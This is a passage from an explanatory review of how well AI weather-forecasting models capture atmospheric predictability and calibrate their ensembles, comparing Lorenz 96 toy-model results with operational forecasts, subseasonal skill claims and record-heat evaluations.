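and the standard deviation reaches 5 after 6.4 days. With an initial error of 0.1, it reaches 5 after 5.4 days. Perfect observations would therefore add only one day. Without the noise, every halving of the initial error would add a day, for ever. A probabilistic AI model could in principle give the right limit in this way, even if its response to a single tiny disturbance were wrong.

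Selz and Craig suggest training a stochastic model directly on the effect, using CRPS and physics-based ensembles that start from tiny perturbations. Such a model would work only for the size of perturbation used in training, and they expect it to be of little use for practical forecasting.

### Whether the missing effect matters now

Today's analysis errors are much too large for the butterfly effect to dominate. In ICON, the early growth rate was nearly constant when the initial perturbations were between 100% and about 10% of the size of today's analysis errors, and it rose only below that. Errors of ordinary size grow directly in the large weather systems, and the AI models reproduce this growth fairly well. After about two days, errors grew at a similar rate in every model that Selz and Craig tested. They see no sign so far that the AI models' lack of a butterfly effect harms operational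 forecasts. Whether AI ensembles are calibrated at ordinary error sizes is a separate question.

Small-scale errors could matter more on days with widespread thunderstorms over North America, or when a tropical cyclone turns into a mid-latitude storm. Selz and Craig mention that downstream forecasts sometimes fail badly in either situation. Averages over many dates could hide such cases.

The effect also matters when researchers use an AI model to estimate the value of better observations. Pangu-Weather would predict the same gain from every tenfold reduction in the initial error, whereas ICON predicts smaller and smaller gains once the initial error falls below 10% of today's. An agency that relied on Pangu-Weather would therefore overestimate the benefit of extremely accurate instruments.

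### Claims of skill beyond two weeks

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit most directly. They adjusted the starting states of GraphCast forecasts for 2020 to minimize forecast error. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and skill lasted beyond 30 days. They conclude that some starting states allow a single forecast to succeed far beyond two weeks, but leave open whether anyone could find those states in real time.

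Such a state is easier to find with hindsight than to observe. The adjustment can also compensate for GraphCast's own errors, so the researchers tested the adjusted states in Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's errors fell by at most 21%, with the largest reduction at four days. Part of the adjustment therefore corrected the analysis, but much of the benefit was specific to GraphCast.

Lorenz's limit comes from the fast growth of small-scale errors, and GraphCast does not reproduce that growth physically. A long predictable range in GraphCast is therefore weak evidence of a long range in the atmosphere. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), which also optimizes starting states for GraphCast, uses a version with a 1° grid and restricts its conclusions to large-scale weather for this reason.

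In October 2026, news reports described skilful forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Paul (2026) wrote in the *Popular Science* article *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* that the method "challenges 50 years of chaos theory". Winn (2026), in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, quoted Judah Cohen, one of the researchers, who doubted that Lorenz's two-week limit was absolute.

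Both reports are based on *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The paper uses an external error model to correct the probabilities from existing ensembles, rather than introducing a new model of the atmosphere. One part of the error model learns the ensemble's systematic errors from past forecasts, and the other blends the forecast with recent observations and the climatological distribution. The final forecast is the average of the two parts' outputs.

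The forecasts concern averages over a whole week, either days 19 to 25 or days 26 to 32. For each place, they give the probabilities of five categories that are equally likely in the long run, such as the coldest fifth of weeks. The study did not score weeks five and six. Its skill score is

1 − (penalty of the forecast)/(penalty of the climatological forecast),

where the penalty is a version of CRPS for categories. A score of 0 means no improvement on climatology, and 1 is perfect.

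From 2016 to 2024, ECMWF's ensemble, after the centre's usual bias correction, scored 0.07 to 0.10 for temperature. The new method raised this by 26% to 37%, to about 0.1 or slightly more. For comparison, a calibrated forecaster would score 0.12 by giving the five categories, from coldest to warmest, probabilities of 8%, 14%, 20%, 26% and 32% in half of all weeks, and the reverse in the other half. When this forecaster gives the warmest category a 32% chance, that category is more likely than usual but still does not occur more than two-thirds of the time.

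These gains are small but real. The method also beat 34 other teams for every variable and both weeks in the autumn 2025 season of ECMWF's international real-time competition. ECMWF's corrected ensemble had already beaten climatology at this range for temperature and pressure, so the method's forecasts are not the first to do so, as Winn's article suggests. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead, which Snell (2026) describes in *AIFS-SUBS*. Guan and colleagues found an average skill of 0.03 for this model in 2025, and their correction doubled it.

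This is consistent with Lorenz's argument, which concerns the exact state of the atmosphere at a given time. A weekly average removes much of the day-to-day weather that nobody can predict weeks ahead. The average can still depend on the ocean, soil and sea ice, which change more slowly than the air. The odds of a warm week three or four weeks ahead can therefore differ slightly from the climatological odds, even though the positions of individual storms become unpredictable much sooner. Guan and colleagues forecast probabilities because they consider a single forecast unable to represent the uncertainty beyond two weeks.

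## What a Lorenz result says about operational forecasts

Suppose a network's 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time on Lorenz 96, and a researcher concludes that the same method will be calibrated on weather. That conclusion assumes that forecasts go wrong for similar reasons in both systems, that the climate and the observing network stay fixed, and that the archive is large enough. It also assumes that researchers know the true state, that the forecast distributions have similar shapes, and that the best method on one system is the best on the other. All of these assumptions can be disputed, though most of the objections can be at least partly answered.

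### Sources of error

In most Lorenz 96 tests, forecast errors come from random perturbations of the same size at every position and from fast variables that the forecast model leaves out. Every position on the ring obeys the same equation, so the errors don't vary systematically with place or time of day. In weather forecasts, they can. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, scored forecasts of the temperature two metres above the ground for all land areas in 2022. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, gave much better calibrated probabilities of extreme heat by day than by night, and AI models improved on it most over mountains. Physics-based models have long simulated poorly the stable layer of air that forms near the ground at night, which has no counterpart in Lorenz 96.

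An external error model trained on an archive from the same forecast system can learn patterns in the errors without information about their causes. If errors are larger at night, for example, it can learn this from the time of day. The causes matter more for an ensemble that represents only some of them. An ensemble that includes initial errors but no model error has 71% of the correct spread if both contribute equally to the variance, and 95% if initial errors contribute nine-tenths. The same method could therefore look poor on one system and nearly calibrated on another.

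### A changing climate and observing network

With a constant forcing F, the statistics of Lorenz 96 don't change over time, but the atmosphere is warming. In a stable climate, the chance that the latest of 44 Julys sets a heat record at a given place is 1 in 44. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that heat records over land now occur several times more often than they would in a stable climate. A network trained on older data could therefore underestimate the probability of such heat.

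Weather centres also change their observations and software. When ECMWF evaluated the second version of its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, in early 2026, it compared forecasts started from the analyses of two successive versions of its physics-based system. Such an upgrade can make the analysis errors larger or smaller than those a network learned from.

Developers can respond by retraining on recent data, and a few years of drift may do little harm. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that a small version of GenCast whose training data ended in 2018 still scored better than IFS-ENS on heat records in 2022. A Lorenz test can show how much drift a method tolerates only if it changes the forcing F.

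### How much data there is for each variable

Sacco and colleagues trained their Lorenz networks on 7,000 analyses of eight variables, or 875 analyses per variable. A global weather state is far larger. Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026), in *Xaurora*, describe an AI weather model with 69 variables on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points, so each state contains

69 × 721 × 1,440 ≈ 72 million values.

Forty years of daily reanalysis provide about 14,600 states, or one for every 4,900 values in a single state. Matching the Lorenz ratio of 875 states per value would take about 63 billion daily states, or 170 million years of weather. Hourly data would add little, because the weather changes only slightly from one hour to the next.

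However, this calculation treats every value as a separate problem, although neighbouring values are strongly correlated and the same physical processes operate in many places. A region 1,000 km across covers about 1/510 of the Earth's surface, so 14,600 global maps contain about 7.4 million regional ones. A network that applies the same weights everywhere can learn from all of them, as Bocquet and colleagues' network did on the Lorenz 96 ring. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that AI weather models learn about rare events from similar events in other regions, which researchers call translocation.

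The regional maps are not interchangeable, because mountains, coasts and latitude affect the weather, and maps from consecutive days are not independent. Sharing data across regions also helps less with checking a forecast than with training the network. A network may learn from storms over Argentina how storms develop over Texas, but only outcomes in Texas can show whether its 90% intervals are right there. By the earlier estimate, checking the intervals to within one percentage point at a single place takes about 95 years. The number of samples per variable is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can learn to forecast, but the shortage of independent outcomes limits what anyone can say about its local calibration.

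### What to use as the truth

Two respected estimates of the same weather can differ on whether an event occurred. Wessel and colleagues counted heat records in 2022 at every land grid point, using the highest ERA5 temperatures of 1979 to 2017 as thresholds. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. About half of the records in ERA5 were not records in the operational analysis.

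The choice of reference dataset can also reverse a comparison. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with IFS-ENS on two-day temperature forecasts. When scored against ERA5, all four had a better CRPS than IFS-ENS. Against the operational analysis, the three trained only on ERA5 had a CRPS 43% to 61% worse than IFS-ENS, while WeatherNext 2, which Google DeepMind had also trained on operational analyses, had a CRPS 31% better.

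Errors in the reference affect the apparent spread as well. Suppose an ensemble has exactly the right spread σ for the true state, and the reference has an independent error with standard deviation r. The measured ratio of spread to error is then

σ/√(σ² + r²).

If r equals σ at a short lead time, the ratio is 0.71, so a perfect ensemble looks much too narrow. Once σ has doubled, the ratio rises to 0.89. Errors that the forecast and the reference share have the opposite effect, as in Sacco and colleagues' six-hour forecasts. The ratio can therefore be misleading in either direction at short lead times.

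Weather stations provide a partial solution. When Wessel and colleagues repeated their comparison at 5,778 stations, the AI ensembles still forecast records better than IFS-ENS did, but their ranges included the outcome much less often. Between 50% and 52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 9% to 21% of the records in the operational analysis. Part of this gap arises because a thermometer measures one spot and a forecast describes a whole grid cell.

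### Distribution shapes and the transfer of failures

The slow variables of Lorenz 96 have a nearly normal distribution, but rainfall and wind speed do not. Many places have no rain on most days and a great deal on a few, and wind speed cannot fall below zero. A method that always outputs a normal distribution can therefore do well on Lorenz 96 and badly on rain. Researchers can reduce this problem by transforming the variables, or by also testing on a system such as Lorenz 63, where the distribution can have two peaks.

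A method that fails on Lorenz 96 may still be useful for real weather if it was designed for a difficulty that Lorenz 96 lacks. In Kühbacher and colleagues' tests, flexible normalizing flows did not improve calibration over a cubic with persistent normal noise. The variables were so close to normal that the flows had little to improve, so the result does not show that they would be useless for rain. In other cases, failures might be expected to carry over better than successes, because Lorenz 96 offers exact data, unlimited samples and an unchanging climate.

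Even for temperature, a more flexible shape can be useful, because a normal distribution that is adequate for ordinary days can be wrong about records. Wessel and colleagues corrected IFS-ENS with ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which here replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution whose mean and variance are adjusted for past errors. The spread of the corrected forecasts matched their errors slightly better than the AI ensembles' spread did. Yet EMOS predicted heat records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred, while the AI ensembles were within about 6% of the observed frequency.

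Whether a failure on a Lorenz system carries over to operational forecasts depends on its cause. Noise without memory should produce too little spread in a weather model too, because it largely cancels there as well. The poor forecasts from Hassanzadeh and colleagues' Lorenz networks with complete data are harder to interpret, because those networks were poorly fitted.

### Whether the ranking of methods carries over

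Some rankings of methods do carry over from Lorenz systems to weather data. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that training with scoring rules gave better calibration than adversarial training on both. In other cases the ranking depends on the score, so there is no single ranking to carry over.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three deterministic AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model tended to do better when the score included only cases in which a record occurred, but the AI models generally did better on scores that covered all cases.

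The two approaches penalize different mistakes. Suppose a forecast is 1°C below the record and the outcome is 1°C above it, which is a miss. The ordinary squared error is 4. If the two values are swapped, the forecast is a false alarm, and a score restricted to observed records ignores it. The threshold-weighted squared error that Biegert and colleagues used gives the miss a penalty of 1 and the false alarm a penalty of 3. The AI models missed more records and the physics-based model raised more false alarms, so changing the score could change which model ranks first. A Lorenz study that reports only one score leaves the same doubt about its ranking, even before anyone applies its method to weather.

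### How well current ensembles are calibrated

For most variables, IFS-ENS has about the right spread after the first few days. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) found that the ratio of spread to error for IFS-ENS was within a few percent of 1 from day three onwards, except for two-metre temperature. Wessel and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 for two-metre temperature over land at short lead times, and about 0.88 at five days. The actual temperature was warmer than every ensemble member far more often than it was colder than every member, so a cold bias probably explains part of the gap between spread and error.

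AIFS ENS has the opposite fault, too much spread. It has run with 51 members alongside the physics-based ensemble since 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes it as better than the physics-based ensemble on most measures of accuracy and reliability. But *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) reported that the original version had too much spread outside the tropics, especially in 500 hPa height. ECMWF's list of known issues includes too much spread in temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up, between days two and eight.

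The training score is unlikely to have caused the excess spread. Lang and colleagues used a version of CRPS that gives slightly less than full weight to the spread term. In the simple normal example used earlier for Ephrati and Woodfield's loss, this weighting would make a two-member ensemble about 5% too narrow. Lang and colleagues suspect the initial perturbations instead. AIFS ENS uses the same ones as IFS-ENS, which include extra perturbations to make the physics-based ensemble reliable. The AI model has smaller errors and probably does not need the extra perturbations.

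The ensemble may also count some uncertainty twice. During training, every member started from the same unperturbed analysis, so the model's random numbers may have had to represent the effect of analysis errors too. If initial error and model error each contribute a variance of 1, adding initial perturbations to a model that already represents both gives a total variance of 3 instead of 2, which makes the spread 22% too large. Lang and colleagues suggest that training with perturbed initial states could help the model separate the two sources of error.

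Several AI ensembles that rely on their own random numbers have too little spread at first. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports this for lead times between 24 and 200 hours and suggests that the lack of initial perturbations may be the cause. Xaurora also has too little spread at short lead times but about the right amount by day 15. The ensemble in *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (Schreck, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) reaches about the right spread by days five to ten. *U-Cast* (2026) reports too little spread in height, pressure and surface wind at short to medium lead times. The regional AI model in *HRRRCast* (2025) has an average ratio of only 0.6, and its developers plan to add initial perturbations.

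A model that is well calibrated for one variable may not be for another. GenCast and WeatherNext 2 were well calibrated for two-metre temperature in Wessel and colleagues' test, but *FourCastNet 3* found that GenCast mostly had too much spread across the variables examined in that paper. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) also warns that an unreliable ensemble can pass both spread-error comparisons and rank histograms, which weather centres rely on heavily.

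### Correction after training

Walt and colleagues corrected Xaurora's spread without retraining the model. They separated each member's departure from the ensemble mean into spatial scales and multiplied the part at each scale by a factor that varied with lead time. They fitted the factors to forecasts for 2021 and tested them on 2022. The overall spread then matched the error much better, and the CRPS improved by up to 15%.

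The correction is the same for every location and weather situation, so it cannot fix errors in how the ensemble's spread varies from one forecast to another. Suppose the correct standard deviation is 1 in calm weather and 1.2 in active weather, but the ensemble's is 0.6 in calm weather and 1.2 in active weather. If both situations are equally common, multiplying the ensemble's standard deviations by 1.16 gives the right average variance. The corrected values are 0.70 and 1.40, which are 30% too small in calm weather and 16% too large in active weather. Xaurora likewise remained overconfident when its spread was small.

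An ensemble corrected with EMOS is a fairer baseline for AI ensembles than the uncorrected ensemble that Sacco and colleagues used in their Lorenz tests. For three-day temperature forecasts, EMOS improved the CRPS of IFS-ENS by 14%, while GenCast improved on IFS-ENS by 17% and WeatherNext 2 by 25%. For this variable, a simple calibration correction therefore could not reproduce the AI models' full advantage.

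### Record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that three deterministic AI models underestimated both the number and the size of records. The errors were larger when the old record was exceeded by a wider margin. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, Zhang's team took this as evidence that AI weather models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented conditions.

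But a perfect forecast of the mean would show the same pattern. Suppose everything is normally distributed and such a forecast explains 80% of the variance. When the outcome is 3 standard deviations above normal, the forecast averages 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 above normal. When the outcome is 4 above, the forecast averages 3.2, so the shortfall grows from 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converted deterministic forecasts into calibrated distributions before scoring them. Two of the same AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

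Ensembles allow a more direct test. Wessel and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on IFS-ENS's Brier score by 24%, GenCast by 21% and EMOS by 14%.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested forecasts of heat further above the old records, measuring the margin in standard deviations of the monthly maxima. For heat at least two standard deviations above the record, WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts scored 61% better than those of IFS-ENS. But the evidence is limited, because such heat occurred in only 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwaves. The improvement came from cases without such heat, because IFS-ENS predicted it 8.3 times as often as it appeared in ERA5. In the 28 cases with such heat, WeatherNext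 2's CRPS was 18% worse than that of IFS-ENS.

Wessel and colleagues, by contrast, found that IFS-ENS predicted too few records. They used a different reference, a finer grid and less extreme thresholds. A physics-based model whose climate differs slightly from ERA5's can easily cross an ERA5 threshold too often, so part of the AI models' advantage on the most extreme heat may come from having learned ERA5's climate.

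The results for wind were more mixed. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast lost their advantage on the most extreme winds at longer lead times, and the small version of GenCast was worse than IFS-ENS throughout. ECMWF also notes in its evaluation slides that its AI models underestimate the magnitude of some types of extreme weather. None of these tests establishes how well the models would forecast truly unfamiliar weather, since a new record in one region may resemble past weather elsewhere.

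### Which Lorenz findings reappear

Networks trained on squared error give too little spread both on Lorenz systems and in weather forecasting. Lang and colleagues report this for the first AI weather ensembles, and ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* explains that smooth forecasts differ too little from one another. Training with a proper score and representing every source of uncertainty help in both settings. Like Sacco and colleagues' networks, AI weather models also fit the errors in the analysis they were trained on. The butterfly effect is missing from AI weather models too, and Chen and colleagues found signs of this even in probabilistic ones.

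Underdispersion appears at different lead times in the Lorenz tests and in several AI weather ensembles. On Lorenz 96, the ensembles of Sacco and colleagues were too narrow at five and ten days, and Kühbacher and colleagues' closures became more underdispersive after the first time unit. Several AI weather ensembles are too narrow at the start and approach the correct spread later. The ensembles' designs probably explain much of this difference. Kühbacher and colleagues scattered their initial states around the exact truth, which makes the early spread look ample, and their closures fluctuated too little in the long run. Many AI weather ensembles leave out initial errors, which matter most at the start, but have about the right variability at long lead times. A designer who relied on the Lorenz results alone would therefore look for underdispersion at the wrong lead time.

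### The dispute over toy models

Philosophers of science have debated how much a very simple model can show about a complex one. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, imagined a forecaster who models a fish population with the rule

x(next) = 4x(1 − x),

where x is the population as a share of its maximum. The true rule is slightly different, but the two never disagree by more than 0.005 in a single step. The model doubles small errors at each step on average, so a difference of 0.005 can grow to 0.5 in about seven steps. Even with the correct distribution of starting values, the forecaster soon gives badly wrong probabilities and loses money by betting on them. Leonard Smith, one of the paper's authors, and others have called this sensitivity to a model's equations the hawkmoth effect. They argued that it undermines detailed probabilities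 from climate models.

Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in two 2016 papers, *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* and *Missing the Forest for the Fish*. They argued that the fish example shows only what can happen in a nonlinear model, not what usually happens in climate models. General theorems about unstable equations do not settle the matter either, because they do not give the size of the error in a particular prediction. A model's adequacy also depends on the question, and climate scientists mostly ask about long-run statistics rather than the state on a certain date.

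This last reply is weaker for weather forecasts, which are for a particular date. But weather forecasters can compare their probabilities with outcomes every day and correct them. Climate scientists can't do this for forecasts 50 years ahead, because they would have to wait too long for enough independent outcomes. A model with errors can still give useful probabilities. IFS-ENS, for example, has imperfect equations, but its spread is close to its error for most variables after three days.

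A single toy example can refute a universal claim, such as the claim that a small error in the equations never matters, but it cannot establish how often the problem arises elsewhere. Likewise, a failure on Lorenz 96 shows that a method is not always calibrated, while a success shows only that the method can be calibrated in at least one case.

### Tests between Lorenz 96 and operations

Researchers can move from Lorenz 96 to operational forecasting in stages, each adding some of the difficulties that Lorenz 96 lacks. This also makes it easier to find the cause when a method fails.

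| Test | What it adds | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two-scale Lorenz 96 with noisy, incomplete observations and changed forcing | model error and unfamiliar conditions | geography and realistic flow |
| Quasi-geostrophic model, a simplified model of large-scale winds | jets and moving storms | moisture and surface processes |
| Simplified global climate model, such as PlaSim | a whole globe with land, sea and rain | realistic small scales |
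| Detailed simulation with artificial observations | small scales and a realistic observing network | errors that the simulation shares with the forecast model |
| Reanalysis of years left out of training | real weather | an exact truth and many independent cases |
| Weather stations | direct measurements | even coverage of the globe |
| Real-time forecasts | changing inputs and no hindsight | a long record |

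Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that PlaSim, a simplified climate model, follows its own equations throughout, whereas ERA5 is not a closed system because observations keep correcting it. PlaSim's true state is therefore known exactly, as in Lorenz 96. With one independent case every ten days, a 1,000-year simulation provides 36,500 cases, enough to measure the coverage of 90% intervals to within about 0.3 percentage points at every grid point. Forty years of reanalysis provide only 1,461 cases, which widens the margin to about 1.5 points.

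Long simulations can also produce extreme events that have not yet occurred. Wessel and colleagues suggest using them to test AI models, and mention experiments that remove extreme events from the training data before retraining. Researchers could try those experiments on Lorenz 96 first, where retraining takes little computation, and then repeat them in a climate model to see whether a network can learn about an extreme in one region from similar events in another.

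Real-time forecasts prevent developers from tuning a method to outcomes they have already seen. They also expose it to software upgrades, missing observations and a gradually warming climate. Before most people receive a forecast, weather centres correct the raw ensemble statistically, combine it with other models and let meteorologists adjust the result. Wessel and colleagues therefore argue that a full evaluation should cover the whole process.
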